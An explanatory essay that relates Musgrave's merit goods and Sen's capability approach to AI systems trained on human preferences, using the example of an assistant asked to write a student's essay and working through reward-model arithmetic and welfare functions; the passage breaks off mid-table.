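# Merit goods and capabilities in AI systems that learn from human preferences

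## What merit goods, capabilities and preference learning are

A merit good is something that a society judges a person to need or deserve, regardless of her own demand for it. Schooling is the usual example. A capability is a person's real opportunity to do or be something, such as to read or to be well fed, whether or not she takes it. Both ideas come from the border of economics and philosophy, and both start from the view that people's choices are an incomplete guide to what is good for them. Many AI systems, meanwhile, learn what to do from what people choose, rate or say they prefer.

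Suppose a student asks an AI assistant for help with an essay. The assistant can write the essay for her, or it can teach her to write it herself by asking questions about her argument and commenting on a draft. Suppose also that most students prefer the finished essay and say so when a developer asks them to compare the two answers. A system that learns from those comparisons will tend to write students' essays for them. Her teachers, and perhaps the student herself ten years later, may think she needed to learn to write. Can a system that learns from preferences represent that need? If so, should the system act on that need when she has asked for something else?

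### Merit goods

The economist Richard Musgrave introduced the idea of merit goods in 1957 and developed it in his *Theory of Public Finance* of 1959. He first used the term "merit wants", meaning the needs, but economists later preferred "merit goods", meaning the things that meet them. Desmarais-Tremblay's *A genealogy of the concept of merit wants* gives free hospitals for the poor and subsidised low-cost housing as the examples of 1957, and adds elementary education, museums and public parks. A market could sell all of these, but people spend their money on other things, and Musgrave's stated reason for public provision was "to correct individual choice".

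The merit-good argument is easy to confuse with economists' two better-known arguments for public spending. The first concerns public goods, such as street lighting, which nobody can keep non-payers from using and which one person's use does not diminish. People want the lighting, but each waits for the others to pay for it. A school can turn away a pupil who has not paid, so the market could provide schooling if there were enough demand. The second argument concerns externalities, which are effects on third parties, such as the protection a vaccination gives the neighbours. It rests on what the neighbours want, and it takes everybody's preferences as they stand. The merit-good argument is about the person who receives the good. Real cases mix these arguments, as Musgrave conceded of education. If guidance is valuable because the student's future colleagues will have to read her reports,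 that is an externality. The merit-good claim is that being able to write makes the student herself better off, whatever she asked for tonight.

Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, thought that this kind of sorting left no valid use for the concept. Desmarais-Tremblay (2016), in *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective*, sets out McLure's 1968 dilemma. If externalities already explain the case, the concept is redundant, and if the concept overrides individual preferences, it has no place in a theory built on them. The second objection rules out merit goods only for someone who accepts such a theory in full. Musgrave did not quite accept it in full, and his and others' defenses of merit goods differ in how much of the theory they give up.

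Desmarais-Tremblay divides "consumer sovereignty", the principle that merit goods violate, into two claims. The first is about people, that they choose rationally and know what is good for them. The second is about value, that all individual preferences, and nothing else, should count in judging social welfare. Someone can reject the claim about people and still accept the claim about value.

The argument from mistaken choice is that many people cannot judge the benefits of a merit good correctly, through ignorance or irrationality, as the Australian economist John Head held in 1969. Education is an awkward case, because lacking it impairs the judgement needed to value it. John Stuart Mill had made the point in 1848: "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". Musgrave thought much the same, and suggested that compulsory education could be justified as a temporary learning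 process. On this argument, the student undervalues guidance because she cannot yet tell what writing well would do for her, or because she gives Monday's deadline more weight than next year's exam. The correction can be modest. In a model that Agnar Sandmo published in 1983, the planner keeps each person's tastes and replaces only her estimates of probabilities with better-informed ones. For the essay, that means accepting the student's wish for a good degree and correcting her estimate of her chances in an exam hall after a term of finished essays.

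Another ground is giving in kind. Taxpayers and donors often care about what the recipient consumes, and would pay for a child's school lunch but not give the same sum in cash. James Tobin argued in 1970 that every citizen should have a minimum of certain scarce goods, including medical care and basic shelter, and Musgrave took this as support for his own approach. In *Merit Goods*, a dictionary entry first published in 1987, Musgrave (2018) acknowledged that such giving "imposes the donors' preferences on recipients". A university that pays for a writing assistant but switches off its ability to produce whole essays would be giving in kind, and the university's preferences, not the student's, would determine what the student receives.

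Musgrave came to favour community values as the basis for merit goods. Desmarais-Tremblay (2021), in *Musgrave and the Idea of Community*, traces how he reached this view after decades of hesitation. In the 1987 entry, Musgrave argues that people accept certain common values as members of a community, even where their personal preferences differ. His examples include historical sites, the environment, and learning and the arts. Such values develop over a long history of people dealing with one another. He denied both that they were mere fashion and that they required an "organic" community standing above its members. A university's expectation that students write their own work is a value of this sort, and it applies even to a student who would rather not. In her case the claim about value no longer holds either, because a complete record of her personal preferences might contain no evidence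 of the good.

In *Merit goods*, Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay (2021) read Musgrave as rejecting the benevolent despot. On their reading, he thought that welfare could override autonomy only if the people supported the policies, directly or indirectly, and could accept them after ideal deliberation. He never worked out in detail how anyone would establish that.

Economists do have a compact way to write the concept down. A social welfare function assigns a number to how well a society is doing. In the usual, individualistic form it is

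W = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where each u is one person's own valuation of her situation. Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay credit Pazner (1972) with the suggestion that merit goods enter the function directly:

W = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, m).

Here m might be the amount of schooling people receive. If m rises while every u stays the same, W still rises. Schooling therefore adds to W beyond the value anyone places on it, which is what McLure objected to.

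### Functionings and capabilities

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced capability in *Equality of What?* (1979) as a way to compare how well people's lives are going. He was dissatisfied with the two standard measures, people's resources and their satisfaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* retells his example of a bicycle, which gives most people transport but gives none to a person without legs. Even if she happens to find the bicycle delightful, she still lacks transport, and neither a count of her possessions nor a measure of her delight would show that.

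In Sen's vocabulary, a *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as cycling to work, being well nourished or reading. Her *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings that are really open to her. *Conversion factors* are the conditions that determine how much of a resource becomes a functioning. They include her physiology, her physical surroundings (a bicycle is less useful where the roads are bad), and social conditions such as public services and norms. The same writing guidance will be less help to a student with untreated dyslexia, or to one who starts her coursework at midnight after a shift, than to a classmate with a quiet room and a free afternoon.

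A person's resources, r, and her conversion factors, c, together determine her capability set, Q(r, c), from which she selects one combination of functionings, b. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may have the same nutritional state, so b is the same for both in that respect. But the person who is fasting has eating in her set and has declined it, while the starving person doesn't have that option. Sen holds that this difference matters to how well each is doing, so an evaluation has to consider Q as well as b.

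The essay example has the same structure. Two students hand in the same AI-written essay, but only one of them could have written it herself, and she used the assistant because she had a busy week. The two students may well have given the assistant the same satisfaction rating.

How much freedom Q represents depends on how valuable its options are, not simply on how many there are. A tenth brand of washing powder adds almost nothing to a person's freedom, whereas getting rid of malaria improves people's capabilities even though, strictly, it removes the "option" of living in a malarial area. So someone has to judge which functionings are valuable and how much. Sen declined to draw up a list (the philosopher Martha Nussbaum did) and left the judgement to public reasoning and democratic procedures. He neither expected full agreement nor thought it necessary. In an example given by the Internet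 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people weight literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 relative to health. They can still agree that one unit of literacy with two of health is better than two of literacy with one of health, because even at 1/2, the highest of these weights, the totals are 2.5 and 2.

A merit good benefits a person when they consume it, while a capability is an opportunity that they may choose not to use. The lists overlap: Sen's "basic capabilities" include education, health, nutrition and shelter, most of which Musgrave could have accepted as merit goods. A government that treats schooling as a merit good aims to get children into classrooms, and it fails if the classrooms are empty. An assistant that treated learning to write as a merit good would steer the student towards guidance tonight. An assistant concerned with her capability would aim for her to be able to write an essay,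 but could let her decline to write this one. The two aims overlap where practice builds the opportunity, since nobody becomes able to write without having written something.

### How AI systems learn from preferences

Preference-based value learning is any method that infers what an AI system should pursue from people's choices, ratings or comparisons. The background is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. The designer of a game can write the reward down, but for many tasks nobody can. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of choosing the better of two short AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer to check against, as there is for who is president. Developers therefore derive the reward from people's preferences.

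One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones (a common version makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its reward), and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Many different reward functions will usually fit. If the student asks for a finished essay every Sunday night, she may not care about writing, or she may care a great deal but plan her weekends badly. The system cannot distinguish these explanations from her requests unless it also models how she plans.

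An assistance game builds that uncertainty into the system's task. A person and an assistant share one payoff, the person's reward, which only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises it as the person acts. Suppose the person is a student, and the assistant gives even odds to "she wants only the grade" and "she also wants to learn". It expects a student who wants only the grade to request a finished essay 90% of the time, and one who also wants to learn to do so 40% of the time, because of deadlines. If she requests one, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she wants only the grade to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), about 69%. The remaining 31% may well be enough to justify a clarifying question. Such an assistant can be cautious about what the student wants, but its target is still her reward, so learning to write counts only if it is part of that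 reward.

For language models, the main method has been training on comparisons, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer generates two answers to the same request and asks a person which is better. After collecting many thousands of judgements, the developer fits a reward model, a function r that scores every answer, so that its scores match the judgements as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores.

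The link between scores and judgements is normally the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Let A be the finished essay and B the guidance, and let 70% of students prefer A. Setting the left side to 0.7 and solving for the difference gives

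r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

So the finished essay scores 0.85 higher than the guidance. Only the difference is meaningful, because scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 5.85 and 5. An even split would give a difference of 0, and a 90% majority about 2.2.

That 0.85 records how often people chose one answer over the other, but not why they chose it or how strongly they preferred it. The number would be the same if every student leaned mildly towards the finished essay and picked it seven times in ten, or if seven students in ten would always choose the essay and the other three badly wanted to learn.

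The training step can also turn a majority preference into a nearly unanimous one. Developers commonly add a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the language model near its starting point. At the optimum, the odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.85/β). If the model began with even odds and β is 1, it produces the finished essay 70% of the time, which matches the share of students who preferred it. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. Real training seldom reaches the exact optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. With a β this small, almost none of the three in ten students who preferred guidance will get it unless they know to ask.

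Lambert raises doubts about the data themselves. Reinforcement learning was developed with fixed rewards, like the score in a game, whereas human preferences drift. They can drift even during a long labelling session, yet the model treats the judgements from that session as independent. People's choices also depend on how the options are displayed on the screen. And the reward model reduces all the dimensions people weighed to a single number.

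By 2026, human comparisons are one of several methods used in post-training, the stage that turns a model of general text into an assistant. Developers also write principles for how the assistant should behave. An AI model can then compare pairs of answers against those principles, and its choices are used in training alongside or instead of human ones. Anthropic published an early version of this method in 2022 under the name "constitutional AI". Where software can check an answer, as with much mathematics and code, the result can serve as the reward. A written principle could tell the AI judge to favour the answer that leaves a student better able to write, even if 70% of students vote the other way. The 0.85 would then no longer be the only influence on the assistant's training. But the principle would reflect the judgment of whoever wrote it, and somebody would have to defend it on one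 of Musgrave's grounds or find a new one.

### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

So far, "preference" has covered several things that can differ. A *revealed* preference is what an observer infers from a choice, such as the student's request for the finished essay on Sunday at eleven. A *stated* preference is what she says when asked, and on a course survey she may well say that she wants to become a better writer. An *informed* preference is what she would prefer with full information and clear reflection. Requests and clicks are evidence of revealed preferences. A comparison between two answers is harder to classify, because the person is making a choice of a sort but also reporting a judgment. A paid rater judging an answer to somebody else's question also does not have to live with the result. Lambert points out a related difference between choice ("what do I want?") and preference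 ("is X better than Y?").

Nobody observes informed preferences directly, and economists have proposed various stand-ins for them. Desmarais-Tremblay collects several from the debate over merit goods. In 1955, John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical ones. In 1976, Kaushik Basu contrasted the choices people make at the time with those they would make in retrospect, and argued that the retrospective choices could justify compulsory education. He thought the two differ because people can judge the quality of some goods only by experiencing them, because people discount the future, and because tastes change. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky added in 1983 that people may vote for things they would not pay for in a shop. Musgrave also allowed for this sort of case. He thought merit goods stay within consumer sovereignty when a person's "higher" preferences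 overrule her "lower" ones.

People's later views of their schooling are an imperfect guide to its value, because the schooling helped to form those views. People in hard circumstances can also come to want less, which Sen called adaptive preferences. Even a fully informed person may not choose the merit good. A nursing student with one compulsory literature module may know precisely what she would gain from writing the essay herself, think it over calmly, and still want it written for her. The argument that people choose by mistake doesn't apply to her, but her university could still hold, on grounds of community values, that she ought to write it herself.

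## The view that preferences, broadly understood, already cover these goods

Preferentism is the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy them. Preferentists can agree that the student would gain from learning to write, but they deny that this gain lies outside her preferences. They think it is a mistake to treat one request on a Sunday night, or one comparison between two answers, as a full record of what she prefers. She also has preferences about her future, the sort of person she becomes and other people. They argue that a system that takes all of these preferences into account already accounts for education and freedom.

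### Preferences over whole lives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known version of this view in AI. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines are uncertain at first about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell means much more by a preference than liking one answer better than another. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he writes that people have "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and every outcome is an entire future. The student's alternatives might be a near-certain good mark on Monday followed by a working life in which she avoids writing, and a less certain mark followed by one in which she writes with ease. Health, learning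 and freedom are all features of futures, so she can have preferences about them.

This view gives a request a fairly modest role. Russell explained on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that someone who asks for coffee does not want it at any price, and would be dismayed if the machine emptied her bank account to get it. He called the request "just a little local manifestation" of an overall preference structure, and he wants the machine to serve the whole structure. The student's request likewise reflects only part of what she wants. If she has told the assistant that she hopes to become a journalist, her own preferences give it a reason to ask whether she would rather have guidance.

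Russell also allows a wide range of evidence: "choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts, and social structures". Paid raters' comparisons are a small part of that. The last two items help the preferentist most, because universities, public libraries and school-leaving ages are artifacts and social structures that people built and continue to pay for. They are evidence that people want learning to happen, even when every student wants a finished essay. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell also argues that because we cannot always articulate our values and needs, we must design machines that respond to them "whatever they are".

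None of this commits Russell to the same list of goods for everyone. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a passage from Russell's book that proposes machines able to predict "for each person, which life that person would prefer", with billions of separate models if necessary. Such machines could give different help to a student who dreams of writing for a living and one who would hate it. Compulsory schooling treats the two students much alike, which a preferentist can fairly count against it.

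Russell illustrates what it means to prefer a life by imagining a person who watches films of her possible futures and chooses between them, but nobody could watch enough of them. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's book, objects that a person could not conceive of all the lives open to her, so something has to simplify them first, and it is unclear where to start. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* instead describes an agent that would connect learned models of people to interactive visualisations. This would save the viewer time but leaves open what the visualisations should include, which matters a good deal for capabilities. A film shows what a person does, so if she can write but never needs to, her film may look just like that of someone who can't. Russell's definition handles this case better than his illustration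 does, since a complete description of a future would include her skills.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin offers some evidence on whether people's preferences extend to learning. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, he looks at the innate rewards from which people learn to value other things, and asks which recognised goods would be missing from a life that scored highly on them. He thinks knowledge, achievement and developed abilities are most likely to be missing. But he also cites psychologists who argue that people have an intrinsic motivation to learn, explore and play. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and abilities. He is cautious about this, because people may have several reward functions, or none.

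### Correcting and filtering preferences

Butlin classes Russell's preferences as dispositions to choose. Such dispositions, like a disposition to ask for a finished essay late at night, are not obviously a good guide to the best life, so preferentists need some way to handle mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that leads inevitably to defeat. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid that conclusion, it has to model how people actually think, including how they make mistakes.

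The economist John Harsanyi had set out the underlying principle in a 1977 essay, which Russell cites. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He held that only true preferences should count towards social welfare. On this view, people can be wrong about what is good for them, but the final criterion is still their own wants. An adviser may therefore correct the student's beliefs about next year's exam but may not supply her with new aims.

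Harsanyi also left some preferences out of the calculation, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering" in a 1986 essay. Society can filter its decisions at the end, for instance by giving people rights that no majority may override, or it can filter preferences before adding them up. Goodin defended filtering preferences, partly because he thought respect for people's preferences can itself be a reason to disregard some of them.

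Russell's slides for a 2019 talk, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, contain the same step for AI: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". One simple way to write it is

U = w + c·v,

where w is a person's own wellbeing, v is somebody else's, and c is how much she cares about it. Suppose learning to write would raise the student's wellbeing by 4, and an envious classmate has a c of −0.5. His envy then takes 2 off the total benefit. Zeroing it out restores the full 4.

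Filtering out malicious preferences helps less with merit goods than it might seem to. A father who wants his daughter kept out of school may sincerely think that she will be happier at home, in which case the filter would not exclude his preference. A filter for misinformed preferences might exclude it, if he is wrong about what makes her happy.

### Preferences about preferences and about other people

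The student may want the finished essay and also wish she were someone who wanted to write. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such second-order desires famous in 1971 with the example of an addict who wants a drug but does not want to want it. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe Stuart Armstrong's proposal to use second-order desires in AI by combining people's ordinary preferences with their "meta-preferences" in a single utility function that would guide the system.

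Much then depends on how the student's preferences are weighted. She may sincerely tell the assistant that she doesn't want to give up an evening to this essay and, when asked, that she wants to become a good writer. Her second-order preference favors the merit good, but it may not always deserve more weight. She may have picked up her wish to love writing from an ambitious parent, and her reluctance may be a better guide to the life that would suit her. Second-order preferences are further evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much they count.

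People have preferences about one another's lives as well. Parents want their children to read, and taxpayers may care that their fellow citizens are educated. In the notation for social welfare used earlier, this means that schooling can enter through each person's own valuation:

W = W(u₁(x₁, m), u₂(x₂, m), …, uₙ(xₙ, m)).

Here each x is what one person has for herself, and m is the amount of schooling in the society. If people care about m, then W rises with it and Pazner's separate term is unnecessary. A separate term would add only whatever value schooling has apart from anyone's caring about it, and a preferentist doubts that it has any. This account also covers Musgrave's school-lunch donors.

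But other people's preferences can outweigh the student's own. Suppose she values having the finished essay tonight 4 points more than writing it herself, and a thousand taxpayers each value her writing it at 0.01 points. Their preferences add up to 10 points, and hers to 4. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1977 that counting such "external" preferences counts some people twice, once for their own lives and again for somebody else's. Harsanyi came to agree, and in 1988 he proposed excluding all external preferences, including kind ones. Under his proposal, the preferences of teachers and taxpayers no longer count, so the value of writing has to come from the student's preferences alone.

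### What it is worth to be able to choose

Economists have a precise way to find some of that value. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered a person who ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later. Suppose that her ranking is complete and consistent, and that she never ranks a menu below a smaller one it contains. Suppose also that if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they add nothing to any larger menu containing it. Kreps proved that her ranking then always fits a simple description: it is as though she were unsure what she will want, and valued each menu by the best option it offers in each possible state. With probabilities written in, the value of a menu M is

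V(M) = Σₛ p(s) · max u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s, u(x, s) is what option x is worth in that state, and the maximum is over the options in M.

Suppose the student has another essay to write next month. In state 1 (probability 0.8), her course runs as usual. In state 2 (probability 0.2), she has to defend the essay in person, so an essay she did not write is of little use.

| | State 1 (0.8) | State 2 (0.2) |
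|---|---|---|
| AI-written essay | 10 | 2 |
| Self-written essay | 6 | 7 |

If she cannot write an essay herself, her menu has only the AI-written one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If she can write, she takes the AI-written essay in state 1 and writes her own in state 2, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. Being able to write is therefore worth 1 to her, even though she uses the ability only one time in five. A system that compared the essays' average values, 8.4 for the AI-written one and 6.2 for her own, would miss this and might conclude that she has no use for writing.

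The ability is worth 5 times the probability of state 2, since writing her own essay gains her 7 − 2 = 5 when that state occurs. If she thinks the chance of an oral defence is 5%, she will value the ability at 0.25. Informing her preferences by telling her that the chance is really 20% raises that value to 1 without changing her aims. The model can also help to decide what the assistant should do tonight. If tonight is an ordinary evening, writing the essay herself leaves her 10 − 6 = 4 worse off. On the generous assumption that one guided evening is enough to teach her, the later gains outweigh this loss only if she has more than four such essays ahead of her.

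Russell reports a similar result for AI assistants. An assistant with no information about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which expand what she can do, because more options are useful whatever she turns out to want. Here too, the options are valuable because her preferences are uncertain. If the assistant became certain that the student would never want to write, it would lose this reason to preserve her ability to write.

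Kreps's second condition rules out a familiar kind of student, one who would rather the assistant refused to write her essay because she knows she will take a finished one if it is available at eleven at night. Her wish for a smaller menu is still a preference, and a model that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001 allows for this kind of temptation. The case is therefore a problem for Kreps's conditions but not for preferentism.

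If state 2 cannot occur, both menus are worth 10 and the ability to write is worth 0. Sen would dispute that the ability is worth 0. He counts a person who is fasting as better off than one who is starving, and he would likewise count a student who could write her essay but never will as better off than one who could not.

A preferentist can reply that the options need a fuller description. Handing in an AI-written essay when she could have written it herself may be a different and better experience for her than handing it in because she had no alternative. If she values the difference at 0.5, the larger menu is worth 10.5 and the ability is worth 0.5, with no uncertainty involved. Kreps's mathematics can also represent the new ranking without redescribing the options, by adding a notional second state in which the self-written essay is ahead by 0.5. Her ranking of menus would then be the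 same whether she cared about the ability for its own sake or thought she might need it.

The reply brings the unused option within her preferences, but the model no longer predicts much, because a modeller can fit almost any ranking if the value of an essay can depend on everything else on the menu. The reply also works only if she cares about the unused option. If neither she nor anyone else values an option that she will never use, the preferentist concludes that it has no value. Sen disagrees, for reasons that concern which options are worth having, not just how many there are, and how people come to want so little.

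### Asking people to weigh capabilities

Health economists have asked members of the public about capabilities directly. ICECAP-A, the Investigating Choice Experiments Capability Measure for Adults, is a questionnaire for judging whether health and social care improves people's lives. It covers five capabilities: stability (being able to feel settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement (being able to achieve and progress) and enjoyment. Respondents rate themselves on each at one of four levels, from no capability to full capability.

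Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, used people's choices to decide how much each level of each capability counts. Interviewers called at randomly selected addresses in Great Britain, obtained interviews at 52% of the eligible ones, and collected complete choices from 413 people. Each person considered 16 imaginary situations and picked the best and worst thing about each. A situation might combine full autonomy and achievement with middling stability and very little attachment or enjoyment. Five capabilities at four levels make 1,024 possible situations, so half the sample saw a balanced set of 16 and the other half saw its mirror image.

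The analysis resembles fitting a reward model. The researchers used a logit model, a relative of Bradley-Terry, which gave a level of a capability a higher value the more often people picked it over another. They then rescaled the results so that having none of the five capabilities scores 0 and having all of them in full scores 1. Attachment and stability each account for about 22% of the scale, and autonomy, achievement and enjoyment for about 18% each. A person with no autonomy and everything else in full would therefore score about 0.82. Respondents put more value on moving up from the lowest levels than on reaching the highest.

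So people can express preferences about what they are able to do, rather than what they do, and standard statistical methods can turn these into weights. An AI developer could similarly show raters two students at the end of term, one with higher marks and one able to write unaided, instead of an essay and some guidance. The results might disappoint an advocate of merit goods. Achievement is the closest of the five to learning to write, and in the raw counts people picked a complete lack of achievement as the worst thing about a situation half as often as a complete lack of attachment.

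*A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* reports that Hareth Al-Janabi and his colleagues interviewed 36 members of the public about what mattered in their lives, drew the five capabilities from the answers, and then held 18 more interviews to settle the wording. According to *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?*, they sought people from a mix of social backgrounds, ethnic groups, and urban and rural areas. The idea of asking what people are "able to" do came from Sen. The 413 people who set the weights did not choose the capabilities, and they had no way to add knowledge, which is not one of the five.

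Using choices to set the weights was itself a judgement. It assumes that values from choice tasks can serve as evidence within the capability approach, an assumption Flynn and colleagues call "Cookson's compromise", after an earlier paper by Richard Cookson. Sen wanted public discussion to settle such weights, whereas these are averages of choices that people made separately. Researchers have since produced a set for the Netherlands, reported in *The ICEpop Capability Measure for Adults Instrument for Capabilities*. But China had no weights of its own, so a 2025 study of Chinese parents, *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, used the choices of 413 British adults to weigh the parents' independence against their friendships.

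### Whether idealised preferences assume a theory of the good

Critics of preferentism suspect that correcting and filtering preferences relies on an unstated theory of the good. Someone has to decide which information is relevant, what counts as reasoning well and which preferences to filter out. An adviser could show the student the figures on exam results, introduce her to a novelist she admires, or tell her how few graduates in her field ever write anything long. Each would be informative, and each might leave her with a different "informed" preference. If the adviser stops as soon as she prefers guidance, the adviser's opinion of guidance has determined which preference counts as informed.

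The best-known idealisation in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004. As Gabriel and Ghazavi explain, it is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be and had "grown up farther together". Knowing more is a fairly neutral condition, but growing up farther together is much less neutral, because it implies a shared upbringing and somebody has to imagine what that would be. Gabriel and Ghazavi also point out that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. More facts may correct the first fault, but a sadist can be well informed and perfectly logical, so removing his preference takes a moral judgement.

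The same difficulty comes up in checking the results. Butlin proposes that a set of values is a good target for AI only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. As a rough test of this, he uses a list of objective goods, including knowledge and the development of abilities. A developer who accepts a model of someone's preferences only when it gives enough weight to learning has used the list to choose the model, and has in effect written learning into the objective.

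Preferentists have a reasonable answer to part of this. People already hold themselves to standards of true belief, consistency and time to think whenever they say they chose by mistake. These standards describe how to arrive at a preference and leave open what it should be. The exclusion of malice is a moral rule about whose claims count against whom. It doesn't specify what would be good for the malicious person, so a preferentist can state it openly without having a list of goods.

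This defence is strongest for plain errors of fact. The likelihood of an oral exam is a factual matter, and the student would want to know it. The defence is weaker for Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind, since it is hard to say which states are suitable without some idea of what a sensible person would choose in them. A neutral correction procedure must also be able to yield a result against the merit good. The nursing student with the compulsory literature module is fully informed and still wants her essay written for her. The preferentist has to accept that she loses nothing by not writing it, unless writing it serves some other preference of hers, or a preference of somebody else's that the preferentist is willing to count.

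## The view that the goods should be written into the objective

Someone who thinks the nursing student does lose something by not writing her essay can count that loss in the objective, whatever she prefers. On this view, an AI system's designers decide which goods matter and include them in the system's objective. Economists have tried this with tax policy for decades, and some of the problems they ran into also apply to AI.

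### Correcting a person's utility

In 1988 the economist Timothy Besley described a planner who accepts a person's own utility function but multiplies the quantity of the merit good by a constant. Schroyen (2009), in *Operational expressions for the marginal cost of indirect taxation*, gives the formula. With g for the merit good and y for everything else the person consumes, it is

U(y, g) = u(y, θg), with θ > 1.

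If g is hours of writing guidance and θ is 2, the planner counts each hour as two. This is meant to give guidance more weight than the student does, but it can make the planner want her to buy less of it. Suppose she buys 10 hours at the full price and would buy 12 at half price. Each counted hour costs half as much as a real one, so by her own tastes she should have 12 counted hours, which is only 6 real hours. The planner therefore wants to cut her from 10 hours to 6, and would tax guidance to do it. Schroyen pointed out this flaw in *An alternative way to model merit good arguments* (2005). It appears whenever demand for the good is inelastic, meaning that the quantity people buy changes proportionately less than the price.

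María Racionero's version of 2001 avoids the multiplication and adds a separate term:

U(y, g) = u(y, g) + f(g),

where f rises with g. Blomquist and Micheletto (2005), in *Optimal Redistributive Taxation When Government's and Agents' Preferences Differ*, give her example of a good that improves people's health, which they do not take into account when they consume it.

This form is easy to transfer to a reward model. The finished essay scores 0.85 higher than guidance in the students' comparisons, so adding a bonus of more than 0.85 to guidance reverses the ranking. With the penalty weight β at 0.1 and even starting odds, a bonus of 0.5 leaves the odds at about 33 to 1 for the finished essay, while a bonus of 1.2 makes them about 33 to 1 for guidance. A large enough bonus can also lead the system to choose an outcome that everyone affected likes less, which is a central complaint of those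 who oppose overruling people.

The students' comparisons can't determine the size of the bonus, because their choices would be the same whether the right figure was 0 or 3. The developer could ask teachers instead. If 80% of them preferred guidance, their comparisons would put guidance ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 ahead, and adding a bonus of about 2.24 to the students' reward would make it match the teachers'. But deciding to follow the teachers' judgement is itself a merit-good judgement that somebody has to defend.

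Blomquist and Micheletto object that Racionero's model has only two goods. With three or more, the planner's extra term also changes the best taxes on the merit good's substitutes and complements, and one of those may even receive a larger subsidy than the merit good. A developer who rewards guidance faces a similar complication, because outlines, model answers and half-written drafts can also teach something. If they earn no bonus, training will replace them with guidance, even for a student whom an outline would have helped more.

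Blomquist and Micheletto let the planner's utility function take almost any form and define a merit good by compensation. Suppose the price of guidance goes up. If the student thinks £5 would compensate her for the rise and the planner thinks it would take £20, guidance is a merit good for her.

Following Kanbur, Keen and Tuomala (1994), they also consider a planner who cares about people's incomes but ignores their leisure. This planner's best policy gives high earners a negative marginal tax rate, which induces them to work more than they otherwise would. An assistant whose objective included a student's writing but not her free evenings could overwork her in much the same way.

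Schroyen's alternative to Besley's formula can limit the planner's extra valuation of a good to a chosen level. His planner values a regular dental check-up more than the patient does, but accepts the patient's valuation of any treatment beyond that. A developer could similarly reward guidance with a bonus only on a student's first five essays. Guidance would then be a merit good up to that minimum, and the student's own preferences would decide beyond it.

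### A capability model for AI

Minimums are central to the fullest attempt to write capabilities into a formal account of AI, which London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, built on Sen's notation. A person's resources, now written x, include information and AI systems. London and Heidari split Sen's conversion factors into personal characteristics, c, such as eyesight or the ability to read, and social conditions, s, such as whether there is a bus to the library and whether local norms allow her to go. She chooses among the resources within her reach and picks a pattern of use, f, and the result is a combination of functionings:

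b = f(x; s, c).

Her capability set, Q, contains every b that she could reach in this way. For the student, x includes the assistant, c includes her current writing skill, and s includes the university's rules on AI. Asking for comments on a draft and asking for a finished essay are two patterns of use for the same resource.

A second function, r, rates each combination of functionings on a list of fundamental capabilities. There is a minimum for each capability, and together these make up a threshold, θ. London and Heidari hold that the minimums should be the same in every society and at every level of wealth. They adjust them only for characteristics such as a profound disability. The set Q* contains the members of Q that meet every minimum at once:

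Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ for every capability}.

Take a student who works night shifts, and consider only two capabilities, thought and health, each with a minimum of 4.

| What she does | Thought | Health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes alone after her shift | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Hands in a finished essay | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Writes with guidance | 4 | 4 | 4 |

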